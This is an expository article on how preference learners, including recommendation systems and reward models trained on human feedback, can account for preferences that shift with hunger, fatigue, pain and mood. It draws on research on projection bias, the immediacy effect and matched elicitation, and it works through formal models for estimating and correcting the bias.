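# Learning a person's preferences from judgments made in different bodily and emotional states

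## Preferences that change with hunger, pain, fatigue and mood

A preference learner is any system that infers what a person wants from that person's choices, ratings or comparisons. Examples include the software that recommends products in an online shop and the procedure that trains a chatbot on human judgments. Such systems work best when preferences are stable, and many are. But the same person may rank the same meals differently before and after lunch, or the same tasks differently at the start and end of a shift. People also tend to mispredict what they will want in a different state. Whoever builds a preference learner therefore has to decide when to ask, whether to record the person's state, how to allow for wrong predictions, and what to do when the person wants incompatible things when hungry and when full.

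### Visceral states

Much of the later research builds on *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996), in which the economist George Loewenstein grouped together drives such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain, and the craving for an addictive drug. He called these visceral factors. By his definition, they feel good or (more often) bad in themselves, and they change how desirable different goods and actions are relative to one another. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive, while fear is unpleasant and makes escape more attractive. A visceral state is a temporary bodily or emotional condition that changes what a person wants. A person is in a hot state when such a factor is strong and in a cold state when it is weak or absent.

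Loewenstein gives reasons to distinguish visceral states from tastes. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the changes usually last. Visceral states come and go quickly with circumstances, such as a missed meal or the smell of cooking, and don't permanently change the person's dispositions. They also affect welfare directly. It is plainly better to be out of pain, whereas whether someone would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question. These rapid changes are a problem for a preference learner because a judgment can accurately report a want that lasts only a few hours.

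The intensity of a state also matters, as sleepiness shows. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly skip an evening out to catch up on rest. Someone sleepier may fail to get up on time, against their own plans. At the extreme, people can fall asleep at the wheel, which is no longer a decision. The middle of this range is probably the hardest for a learner to interpret, because the behaviour still looks like an ordinary choice even though the person would disown it.

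Loewenstein describes how a visceral state, as it intensifies, narrows attention to whatever relieves it, to the present, and to oneself at the expense of other people. He thought the focus on the present was limited to goods related to the state, so a hungry person would be short-sighted about food but would probably choose between money now and money later much as anyone else does. However, the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment that compared people who had fasted for ten hours with people who had eaten within the previous two, and reports that hunger also affected decisions about non-food items. It would therefore be risky to assume that hunger matters only when the question is about food.

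### Two directions of misprediction

Changes of state cause trouble mainly because people only partly foresee how their wants will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, reviewed evidence on hunger, ownership and illness and concluded that people usually get the direction of the change right but underestimate its size. Someone planning a summer holiday in winter knows that July will be warmer, but may still pick a destination that turns out to be too hot. This tendency to predict that future tastes will be too similar to present ones is called projection bias. In their notation, u(c, s) is the utility of consuming c in state s, and the predicted utility falls between the utility in the future state and the utility in the current one, at a point set by a weight α.

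People make this error in both directions. In a hot-to-cold misprediction, a person in a hot state misjudges what they will want once it has passed, as when a hungry shopper fills a trolley with food that will look unappealing after dinner. In a cold-to-hot misprediction, a person in a cold state underestimates a drive that will return. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) gives the example of someone who announces after a huge dinner that they will skip breakfast, then eats it as usual. *Changing Places*, a review by Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), describes a more serious case, in which heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose of an opioid put less value on an extra dose to be received five days later than addicts who were still waiting for their maintenance dose.

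Researchers have demonstrated cold-to-hot errors more often than hot-to-cold ones, but this may be poor evidence of which are larger. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that cold-to-hot errors have been studied more because they bear on addiction, sexual behaviour and other practical problems. Read and van Leeuwen add that people spend relatively little time in hot states and seldom plan ahead while in one. They also see reasons why predicting in either direction could be harder. People in a hot state should find a cold state easy to imagine because it is familiar, but they may be too absorbed in the present to try.

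People struggle to remember what another state was like, partly, it seems, because memory stores the circumstances of a feeling better than the feeling itself. Loewenstein cites a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley in which 59% of respondents could recall some aspect of how a past pain had felt, 41% could recall nothing of the sensation, and nobody re-experienced it. Introspection is also unreliable. According to Van Boven and colleagues, an emotion redirects attention, makes events seem closer, affects how people interpret ambiguous things and pushes them toward particular actions, and people have little awareness of this while it happens. Experience does not obviously help. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein says that people keep mispredicting their hot-state behaviour however many times they have moved between hot and cold states.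 If he is right, a preference learner cannot avoid the problem by asking only people who have often been in the other state.

### What a single judgment mixes together

In a 1984 study that Loewenstein discusses, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women to make a non-binding decision about anaesthesia before they went into labour. A majority wanted to give birth without it. Most of them changed their minds after labour began and the pain set in, including women who had given birth before.

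Suppose a system has on file only the woman's earlier answer that she wants no anaesthesia during the birth. She may have been reporting what she wanted at the time, because a birth without drugs appealed to her. She may have been predicting that the pain would be bearable and that she would not ask for relief. Or she may have been giving an instruction, fully expecting to ask for relief and wanting the staff to refuse. How the staff should respond when she does ask depends on which she meant. If she was making a prediction, it was wrong and the staff should drop it. If she was reporting what she wanted, the answer was true when she gave it but no longer is. If she was giving an instruction, her request doesn't refute it, because she expected to make that request.

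The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, uses two hotel guests to distinguish predicting from imposing. The first knows that he will want to watch the late movie, so he makes sure his room has a television. The second makes the same prediction about himself but asks for a room without one. One could not tell from the booking record alone whether the second traveller dislikes television or likes it too much.

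Whether a person asks for a constraint on their later self depends both on what they want for that self and on how well they foresee its behaviour. In Loewenstein's account, people in a cold state feel free to give tomorrow's discomfort whatever weight they think it deserves, so they have no qualms about placing the alarm clock across the room. But people also underestimate how strongly the discomfort will affect them, and someone who expects to get up easily sees no need to move the clock.

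A careful experimenter can measure these quantities separately. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants over seven weeks. The participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates, and they also predicted how many they would choose when the work was immediate. They wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when asked right after a bout of work than when asked before it. Fatigue is a natural explanation, and the result suggests that answers can depend on when in a work session the question is asked.

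Distinguishing an instruction from a prediction doesn't settle whether to obey the instruction. Schelling opens with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them not to, but they go ahead, and afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling expects his audience to side with the sailors and thinks most everyday cases are about as easy. He is less comfortable with the hard ones, partly because he is not impartial. He points out that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed doesn't contribute to the argument.

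### The grid of elicitation and target states

The elicitation state is the state a person is in when they give a judgment, and the target state is the state they will be in when they feel the consequences. One drive with two levels gives four combinations of these states. Read and van Leeuwen used the four combinations to organise an experiment on office workers' choice of snacks. They labelled them HH, HS, SH and SS, where H means hungry, S means satisfied, and the first letter is the elicitation state.

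| | Target state: hungry | Target state: satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Elicitation state: hungry** | HH: matched | HS: hot-to-cold prediction |
| **Elicitation state: satisfied** | SH: cold-to-hot prediction | SS: matched |

Only the diagonal cells, HH and SS, are matched elicitation, meaning that the person gives the judgment in the same state in which they will live with the result. The other two cells require the person to imagine a state they are not in. Adding states lowers the share of matched cells, so with five states, only five of the 25 cells are matched.

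The two cells in each column of the grid share a target state, so if comparable groups answer differently there, the difference comes from the state they were in when they answered, which indicates projection bias. The two cells in each row share an elicitation state, so a difference between them shows that people make some allowance for the state they will be in later.

The case for treating the diagonal cells as true preferences depends on Read and van Leeuwen's normative premise that when a decision has delayed consequences, the preferences that should count are those that will hold when the consequences arrive. Loewenstein and colleagues say more conditionally that the snack data fit their theory if the diagonal cells are treated as true preferences. Someone who asks for a hotel room without a television rejects Read and van Leeuwen's premise, at least for that evening.

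The grid also leaves out delay. People give extra weight to whatever happens now, a tendency called the immediacy effect, and it can reverse a choice even when the visceral state stays the same. Read and van Leeuwen give an example in which a healthy option yields 25 units of utility in the first period and 200 in the second, an unhealthy one yields 100 in each, and the person counts anything later than the present at half its value. If consumption starts now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150, so the person prefers the unhealthy option. If both start one period later, the person halves all the values and prefers the healthy option, by 112.5 to 100. So someone who is hungry when choosing for next week, and equally hungry when the day comes, may still choose differently then.

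### How a preference learner turns judgments into scores

Many preference learners start from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the better one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of turning such picks into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option y a score r(y) and assumes that the probability of a person preferring y to an alternative y′ depends only on the difference between the scores:

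P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences between scores count, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that produces these scores. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the function to make the comparisons people made as probable as possible under the formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train a second system, such as a chatbot or a robot controller, to act in ways that earn high scores from the reward model. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the two phases typically alternate, with people judging new behaviour and developers updating the reward model on their answers.

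The formula gives probabilities, so it allows for a person sometimes picking the lower-scoring option, but it has no term for the person's state when judging. If someone picks the stew when hungry and the salad when full, the basic model gives each dish one score and treats whatever the scores cannot explain as chance.

There are four main ways to respond:

1. A designer can match the state, asking for each judgment in the state in which the person will feel the outcome, which addresses misprediction by removing the need to imagine another state.
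2. A designer can record the state and fit a state-conditional reward, written r(x, y | s), where x is the situation or prompt, y the option and s the state of the person judging, which addresses the inability of a single score to represent rankings that differ between states.
3. A designer can model the projection, estimating how far predictions lean toward the current state and correcting for it, which addresses the shortage of matched judgments when people must decide in advance.
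4. A designer can seek cross-state endorsement, adopting a rule only if the person accepts it both in the state that it protects and in the state that it restricts, which addresses conflicts where one state wants to bind another and better prediction would not settle whose wishes should prevail.

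## Experiments that compare matched and mismatched states

Matched elicitation is easy to test in principle. An experimenter asks some people for a judgment while they are in the target state and others while they are not, then observes what both groups choose when the time comes. Researchers have mostly studied hunger and tiredness this way, which come and go within hours and do little harm.

### Hungry and satisfied choosers

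Read and van Leeuwen ran their snack experiment on 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The employees did not know they were in an experiment. Researchers said they were giving away free snacks and would return in a week at a stated time of day, and they let each person choose a snack in advance. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar.

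Half the employees chose right after lunch, when most people are satisfied, and half chose late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. The researchers split each half again by delivery time, making four groups of 50. A week later they returned and let everyone choose again. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had first picked, so the researchers stressed that there was plenty of everything and denied knowing what anyone had chosen.

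| State when choosing ahead → state when eating | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Chose unhealthy on the day | Switched to unhealthy, among those who first chose healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry → hungry (matched) | 78% | 92% | 82% |
| Hungry → satisfied | 42% | 82% | 69% |
| Satisfied → hungry | 56% | 88% | 82% |
| Satisfied → satisfied (matched) | 26% | 70% | 62% |

The figures for the day itself are calculated from the published switching rates. Using the paper's head counts instead would change the two mixed cells from 42% and 56% to 44% and 54%, which doesn't affect the argument. The counts are probably off by one person each, because the switching rates fit only the percentages given here. Twenty people out of 29 rounds to 69%, but no whole number out of 28 does.

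Among people who would be hungry at delivery, those who chose while hungry picked unhealthy snacks 22 percentage points more often than those who chose while satisfied. Among people who would be satisfied at delivery, the difference was 16 points. Both differences are signs of projection bias, though people partly allowed for their future state. Satisfied choosers picked unhealthy snacks 56% of the time when they knew the snack would come late in the afternoon, compared with 26% otherwise.

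Read and van Leeuwen use this allowance to measure what they call the empathy gap, the failure to take the perspective of a future self in another state. This seems backwards, since a person with perfect foresight would make the largest allowance. But their conclusion that people err about equally in both directions still holds, because the asymmetry between the two directions is six points whichever way one subtracts, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 50.

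A more serious worry is that more than hunger changes between lunch and half past four. People also get more tired, and they may like different foods at different hours. In *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, de-Magistris and Gracia (2016) object to using the time of day as a stand-in for hunger and describe an auction that avoids doing so. They recruited 98 Spanish shoppers for sessions at one o'clock, before lunch, and excluded nine who weren't hungry. The shoppers bid on four versions of a sheep's milk cheese, for delivery the next day either before or after lunch. After three rounds, they ate tortilla, vegetables and squid until they felt full, then bid for three more rounds.

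Hungry shoppers offered an average of €1.29 per 100 grams for cheese that would arrive before lunch and €1.15 for cheese that would arrive after it. Once full, they offered €1.22 and €1.00. Hunger at the time of bidding added 7 cents in the first case and 15 in the second, although the cheese and delivery times were the same. Every shopper bid hungry first and full second, so boredom or practice might have lowered the later bids. De-Magistris and Gracia reply that bids had levelled off by the third round and fell again only after the shoppers ate. That is a fair reply, though a group that took a break without eating would have made it stronger. They also count the higher bids for pre-lunch delivery as a sign of projection bias, but these bids aren't a sign of it, because anyone who correctly foresaw being hungry would also bid more for that delivery.

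Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel of the California Institute of Technology found a similar pattern when hungry and full people bid on foods to eat later in either state. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*, hungry people overvalued food they would eat when full about as much as full people undervalued food they would eat when hungry. Fisher and Rangel traced both errors to how tasty people expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste. Perceived healthiness seemed to play no part. If the same holds for the office workers in Amsterdam, hunger made them want the crisps more, but they still knew that fruit was better for them.

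### What matching does not fix

A canteen manager who knows about projection bias might consult only the people who chose after lunch for delivery after lunch on a later day, because their states matched. The manager would order fruit for 74% of them, but on the delivery day 70% of the same people would take something unhealthy.

Among people who were satisfied both times, 62% of those who first chose fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, even though matching had removed the effect of hunger. Among people who were hungry both times, the figure was 82%. Across all four cells, only about five of the roughly 100 people who first chose an unhealthy snack ended up with fruit. The shift toward unhealthy snacks was 44 percentage points in the satisfied group, at least twice as large as the effect of being in the wrong state. It was only 14 points in the hungry group, but most of them had chosen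 an unhealthy snack to begin with, which left little room for change.

This is the immediacy effect, and Read and van Leeuwen explain why they don't call it an empathy gap. A hungry person choosing a snack for an afternoon when they will also be hungry can tell what they will want from how they feel now. They are like a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. The smoker feels the craving while making the promise, so they know how strong it is, but they ask their later self for restraint they would rather not show now. On this reading, choosing fruit in advance is closer to an instruction to the later self than to a failed prediction. A difference between men and women fits this reading. Women chose slightly fewer unhealthy snacks than men a week ahead but significantly more on the spot, which one would expect if women are more inclined than men to see sweet food as a pleasant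 vice, as an earlier survey had found.

The two effects also enter the arithmetic at different places. Economists often write the value of a stream of experiences, seen from the present, as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here u₀ is the utility felt now, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of later periods. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which grows with each period of delay. The factor β is an extra discount on all later periods. A person with β = 1 has no immediacy effect, and economists call a β below 1 present bias. Projection bias distorts the utilities rather than these weights. An experimenter can therefore measure β by varying the delay while holding the state fixed, and measure projection bias by varying the state while holding the delay fixed.

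Read and van Leeuwen did not ask participants to predict what they would choose on the day, so their claim that people knew their future desires is an inference. Someone may know exactly how hungry they will be and still not expect to give in. The transcription experiment in Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* had participants predict their later choices as well as make them. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was to start at once than for any future date. This gives an estimated β of 0.83, meaning that tedium now counted about 1.2 times as much as the same tedium later. Fatigue had an effect of similar size (4–12%) in the same experiment.

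The participants predicted their own behavior poorly. By the published estimate, they understood no more than 24% of their present bias, which would mean that they expected to behave as if β were about 0.96 or higher. The abstract on Rabin's page gives 9–18%, based on estimates for individual participants. If office workers are like this too, many of those who asked for fruit predicted wrongly after all, and putting them in the right state could not have corrected the error because they were already in it.

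More recent work also finds an immediacy effect but differs on how far people foresee it. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a similar transcription experiment online over three days. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day and predicted a difference of 10%. The estimates of β for effort lay between 0.70 and 0.79, and participants' predictions implied a β of 0.80 to 0.88, so they foresaw a good part of the effect. For money, the estimates of β ran from 0.95 to 1.09, with no clear immediacy effect on average. About as many people leaned toward the future as toward the present.

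Cerrone and colleagues had participants choose before the day's tasks and predict their later choices after them, so participants were more tired when predicting than they would be when choosing. Projection bias may therefore have lowered their predictions and made them look more aware of their present bias than they were. The experiment did not vary tiredness separately, so it's hard to know how much this matters.

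People seem to notice present bias more easily in others than in themselves. In *Asymmetric Naïvete*, Fedyk (2025) estimated a β of 0.82 for a tedious online task and found that participants were barely aware of their own present bias but expected other people to behave as if β were 0.87. A friend or colleague might therefore predict better than the person in question whether that person will put off an unpleasant job. The reverse seems to be true of fatigue, as a later part of this section explains.

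### Tiredness that looks like impatience

Projection bias and the immediacy effect can hide each other. In an invented example, a task causes 10 units of displeasure when a person is fresh and 16 when they are tired. A tired person is asked about doing it tomorrow, when they will be fresh again. With a weight α of 0.3 on their current state, they predict 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8 units. Because the task is in the future, they then discount this by a β of 0.83, which gives 9.8. An analyst who compares this with the 10 units that a fresh person assigns to doing the task today would conclude that people hardly discount the future, when the tired person in fact discounted it by 17% and overestimated tomorrow's displeasure by 1.8 units.

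Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, set out to show this confusion in real choices. The 430 participants completed two online sessions two days apart. In each session, they did ten tedious tasks, counting the zeros in a matrix four times the usual size, then took a two-minute break and possibly did one extra task for more pay. They stated the lowest payment they would accept for the extra task, once for doing it later the same day and once for doing it in two days. Half answered after their first counting task, when they were fresh, and half after their ninth, when they were tired. The two-minute break meant that both groups would face the extra task in much the same condition.

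Their answers nevertheless depended on when Zhang asked. For more work later that day, fresh participants wanted about 34 pence, 21% less than the 44 or so that tired participants wanted. For more work in two days, fresh participants again wanted about 34 pence, 11% less than the 38 or so that tired participants wanted, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

Suppose an analyst doesn't know who was tired and estimates a two-day discount factor by dividing the wage for future work by the wage for work today. Dividing a fresh person's future wage by a tired person's wage for today gives 0.77, which looks like steep impatience. The reverse pairing gives 1.11, which would mean that people mind future work more than present work. A careful analyst would avoid these extreme pairings, but the problem persists even when both answers come from the same state. Zhang's estimates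 imply a factor of about 0.98 for fresh participants and 0.87 for tired ones, so whether people in this experiment discounted the future at all depended on whether they were tired when asked.

Measures of patience outside the laboratory may have a similar flaw. In a survey after the experiment, Zhang found that a questionnaire on how prone people were to such misperceptions helped predict whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, whereas standard measures of time preference did not. The standard measures did help predict saving, but the questionnaire did not. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that misprediction matters most when a person's condition changes a lot, which happens much more in illness than in financial decisions.

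By the second session, everyone had been through the whole sequence once. Participants whom Zhang asked late in the work still reported being more tired than those asked early, with averages of 4.2 and 2.6 on a seven-point scale, but they no longer asked for more money. They also predicted about the same tiredness for the additional task. Anchoring on the earlier answers can't easily explain this. Zhang had balanced the groups so that each contained equal shares of people who had first answered fresh and tired, so if participants had merely repeated their earlier answers, both groups would have landed midway between the old averages. Instead, the gap closed mostly because the tired group asked for less than before.

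Zhang concludes that people originally erred because they lacked information about how they would feel after the rest, and relied instead on how they felt at the moment. This is in tension with Loewenstein's view that people keep mispredicting however often they have moved between states. It is also in tension with the snack experiment, since people are very familiar with how hungry they feel after lunch and before dinner. Perhaps experience helps most when a situation is new and recurs soon afterwards, as it did here within two days. One null result in one kind of task cannot establish that, but it is a reason to give people a trial run before asking for their preferences about something unfamiliar.

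### Guessing what other people will want

Many judgments concern somebody else's state. A manager assigns overtime to a team that has been working since dawn, and a nurse guesses how much pain a patient can stand. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, tested such guesses with another counting task, in an experiment with 1,566 people on the online labour platform Mechanical Turk. One group, the workers, did either five rounds or twenty, at about 75 seconds a round, and then said how many more they would do for a bonus. Fresh workers offered 10.6 extra rounds per dollar and tired workers 6.8. (The tired workers faced a $3 bonus and the fresh ones $2, which on its own would have lowered the rate per dollar, but by the researchers' calculation only to about 8.7.)

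A second group of 666 people, the predictors, did the same work and guessed the workers' average answers, with a 50-cent bonus for each guess that came close. When predictors were in the same state as the workers, their average guess was almost exactly right, at 10.8 for fresh workers and 6.7 for tired ones. When the states differed, the guesses shifted toward the answers typical of the predictor's own state.

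| Predictor's state → workers' state | Average first guess (rounds per dollar) | Workers' true average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh → tired | 10.2 | 6.8 | about 50% too high |
| Tired → fresh | 8.4 | 10.6 | about 21% too low |

This is perhaps the clearest evidence for matched elicitation, because here there was a true answer to compare the guesses with. But it holds only for averages. Individual guesses by predictors in the right state still missed the true number by ten or eleven rounds, when the truth was 20 or 21. A system would therefore do well if it pooled many matched guesses, but not if it relied on a single one.

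The two errors probably have different causes. Fresh predictors had not yet done twenty rounds, so they may not have known how dreary the work would become. Tired predictors had been fresh about twenty minutes earlier, and the researchers had told them beforehand that they would be guessing about fresh workers. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch therefore treat the tired predictors' 21% error as the better measure of projection, and suggest that somewhat more than half of the fresh predictors' 50% error came from uncertainty about the task.

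One group of predictors guessed twice about fresh workers, meaning those who had done five rounds. Their first guesses, made when they were equally fresh, were accurate. After fifteen more rounds, they lowered their guesses by about 19%, and the share close enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter. Nothing they learned in those rounds could have improved their view of fresh workers, because they had already been in the same position. The researchers acknowledge that tired predictors may have learned how tedious the task was and wrongly assumed that fresh workers knew this too. Either way, a preference learner that lets people revise earlier ratings at the end of a long session may be replacing better ratings with worse ones.

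People predicted their own choices somewhat more accurately than other people's. Another 298 workers predicted, while fresh, how many rounds they would agree to do once tired. They predicted 22 on average and later agreed to 17, an overestimate of about 30%, compared with 50% when workers made predictions about strangers. Of the 298, 93 overestimated by enough to lose the accuracy bonus, and only 23 underestimated by as much. The total error is what matters for practical purposes, but the difference doesn't show that projection is weaker within a person than between people, since fresh workers may also be less uncertain about their own tolerance for boredom than about other people's.

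People projected their current state onto their own future about as strongly here as elsewhere. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that Augenblick and Rabin estimated α at between 0.27 and 0.53 in the transcription experiment. They warn that this estimate depends on strong assumptions about how effort becomes more unpleasant as people tire.

### The practical costs of matching

Although hunger returns every day, Read and van Leeuwen had to visit each workplace twice, a week apart and at fixed hours. They began with 60 people per cell to be sure of finding 50 at the right time. An experimenter can produce some states instead of waiting for them, but this also takes time. In the counting experiment, people worked for about six minutes before answering while fresh and about 25 minutes before answering while tired. Someone who wants to know what a person will want during a panic attack has to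 wait for one, and the decision may already have been made by then.

The designer also has to know what the target state will be. In Zhang's experiment, the additional task came after a two-minute break, so neither the fresh group nor the tired group was quite in the target state. The right time to ask people was after the break, rather than while they were still tired from the job. Outside a laboratory, people often experience an outcome in several states. For example, a person who buys a mattress will lie on it when exhausted, ill and wide awake.

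Asking people what they will want can change what they later want. In the snack experiment, people who had planned on fruit were more likely to eat fruit, and the four cells kept the same order in their final choices as in their advance choices. In the counting experiment, workers who had predicted their own willingness later agreed to 17 rounds, while tired workers who had made no prediction agreed to about 20. Nobody set out to test this effect, and the difference in rounds is only just significant. Still, a learner that collects both a calm answer and a matched one from the same person cannot assume that the first did not affect the second.

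Questioning people who are hungry or bored raises few ethical problems, but questioning people in pain or panic raises more. A question takes up attention that a frightened person may need for coping, and consent given in agony is open to the same doubts as the preferences being studied. Asking is easiest to justify when the answer brings immediate help. The women in Christensen-Szalanski's study had to decide about anaesthesia during labour anyway, so listening to them then imposed no extra burden. Questioning a patient in severe pain to predict what other patients would want is much harder to justify. Researchers could seek permission beforehand, while the person is calm, but that permission depends on the person's cold-to-hot prediction of how much they will mind being questioned.

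Strong states absorb attention, so they may also make people answer carelessly. Zhang found no such decline in quality: tired participants spent as long on their wage decisions as fresh ones and made no more counting errors. They rated their tiredness in the first session at about 5 out of 7 after nine tedious tasks. This suggests that ordinary fatigue doesn't make answers careless, but the result may not extend to much more intense states, such as the pain of a kidney stone.

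Finally, dropouts can distort the comparison. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment, 55 workers left the fresh group and 88 left the tired group. Among those who stayed past the first minute, 90% of the fresh group and 81% of the tired group finished. The people who quit were probably the ones who could least stand the task, and their answers would have lowered the average for tired workers. If so, the real difference between fresh and tired people is larger than the one measured.

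Paying people to finish a study helps to keep them in it. Zhang paid a £10 completion bonus on top of £4 per session and lost only 22 of the 452 people who had finished the first session, in similar numbers from each group. Cerrone and colleagues also paid a completion bonus, but they analysed only 80 of the 138 people they recruited, partly because some dropped out and partly because they excluded those with the most inconsistent answers. Most preference learners outside the laboratory offer no bonus. An app that asks nurses to rate their rota at the end of a night shift will mostly collect answers from the nurses least tired by the shift.

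## Estimating and correcting projection with a formal model

When a designer can't question a person in the target state, they can question the person in another state and adjust the answer. The adjustment requires a formula for how people's predictions are biased toward their current preferences, and an estimate of how large that bias is. Economists have had the formula since 2003, but the estimate is harder to get.

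### The simple projection bias model

Loewenstein and colleagues consider a person who is now in state s′ and has to predict the utility of consuming c in a future state s. They write the prediction as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

Here u(c, s) is the utility the person will get from c in the future state s, and u(c, s′) is the utility c would give them in their present state s′. The tilde marks a prediction, and the vertical bar means "as seen from". The prediction is correct when α = 0, while α = 1 means the person expects their future tastes to be exactly like their present ones. Suppose a sandwich is worth 10 units to someone when hungry and 2 when full. With α = 0.25, the hungry person predicts that it will be worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 after dinner, and the full person predicts that it will be worth 8 when they are hungry again.

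The person in this model knows which state is coming and misjudges only how much it will change their tastes. They don't notice the error while making it, but Loewenstein and colleagues allow that someone may know in general that they overbuy when hungry, and so avoid shopping on an empty stomach. A designer should find out whether people already make such allowances, because adjusting an answer the person has already adjusted would overcorrect it.

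Some mispredictions don't distort choices. In a 2002 working paper, Loewenstein and colleagues proved that a person with projection bias sticks to their plans if the difference in utility between any two options is the same in every state. In their example, a student starts smoking and plans to quit at graduation. She will quit as planned if she underestimates only the damage to her health, but she may not if she underestimates the craving. The Bradley-Terry model also depends only on differences in utility, so a preference learner can ignore a mood that makes every meal less enjoyable by the same amount. It must account for states that change which meal the person prefers, or by how much.

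That model can include projection. Let Δ(s) be the score of option y minus the score of option y′ in state s. Someone in state s′ who judges for state s then prefers y with probability σ((1 − α)Δ(s) + αΔ(s′)). In a matched judgment, the two states are the same and α drops out. A designer who records both states for each comparison could therefore estimate the scores and α together.

Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a single α is too restrictive as a general definition. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine predicts their preferences under thirst exactly as badly as their preferences under addiction. It also rules out people predicting hunger well when full but fullness badly when hungry. The working paper offers a version with a separate α for each kind of state, but this version requires utility to be a sum of separate parts, so it fails if, for example,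 tiredness changes how much hunger matters. The most general version drops the formula and requires only that predictions lie between present and future tastes, and that they get worse as the two states get further apart. They know of no direct evidence for the second requirement. This version probably describes more people, but it doesn't tell a designer how much to correct.

*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) applies the same formula to tiredness, and its examples suggest which data a learner can trust. A student with α = 0.5 gains 3 units from each hour of study, and carrying on becomes one unit more unpleasant with every hour. She should stop after three hours. When fresh, she plans to study for six. After two hours, she lowers the plan to four, and after three she stops. She stops at the right time despite her mistaken plans, because deciding whether to go on for another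 minute requires no prediction. A learner could therefore infer her preferences correctly by watching when she stops, but holding her to her first plan would make her study twice as long as she should.

Behaviour also misleads when it depends on a forecast. Another student with the same α faces a college application that takes six hours and is worth 12 units to her, but only if she finishes it. The work will cost her 18, so she shouldn't start. But she expects a cost of only 9 when she is fresh, according to Kaufmann's formula. Her expected cost for the remaining hours rises to 12 after two hours of work and then falls. It never exceeds the reward, so she finishes the application. An observer who assumed she had foreseen the cost would conclude that the application was worth at least 18 to her.

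### Recovering α from the snack experiment

The advance choices in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment are enough for a rough estimate of α. In the matched cells, 78% of choices were unhealthy among hungry people and 26% among satisfied people. If these figures show the true preferences in the two states, the preferences differ by 52 percentage points.

Hungry people choosing for a satisfied self should have picked unhealthy snacks 26% of the time, but they did so 42% of the time. They moved 16 of the 52 points toward their current state, so

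α = (42 − 26) / 52 ≈ 0.31.

Satisfied people choosing for a hungry self should have picked unhealthy snacks 78% of the time and did so 56% of the time, so

α = (78 − 56) / 52 ≈ 0.42.

Choice shares are only a proxy for utility. A share of 78% means that 78 people in 100 preferred the crisps or chocolate, but it does not show how strongly. If hunger makes someone like crisps a little more but they still choose an apple, the share does not change. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a somewhat better scale, because in the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between the two options' scores. On that scale the two estimates are about 0.31 and 0.44, so the choice of scale matters little here.

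The small sample matters more. If we treat each cell as 50 independent choices, each estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to distinguish the two groups' estimates. A single α fitted to both groups is about 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.10.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe another experiment that allows a check using dollar prices. People who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners guessed $4.39, which gives an α of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for non-owners. Owning a mug is not a visceral state, and these people were predicting strangers' prices. But a price is closer to utility than a choice share is, and projection was again about equally strong in both directions.

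### Filling in a missing answer

Suppose a designer has both mismatched cells and only one of the matched ones. If α is the same in both directions, the two mismatched answers add up to the same total as the two true preferences, because whatever one prediction gains from the current state the other loses. So α cancels, and the designer can find the missing cell by subtraction:

56 + 42 − 78 = 20.

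The observed figure was 26%. The prediction missed it by six points, which is within its standard error of about 12 points, whereas the hungry group's uncorrected 42% was off by 16. The method is more accurate for the mugs. It estimates the non-owners' price at 3.93 + 4.39 − 6.37 = $1.95, and the true average was $1.85.

This requires people in both states to answer questions, which may be just what the designer can't arrange. If the hot state is a panic attack, all the answers will come from calm people. They can say what they want when calm, and they can predict what they will want when panicking. In the snack data, the equivalent cells are 26% and 56%, and the estimate for the hungry state is

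(56 − α × 26) / (1 − α).

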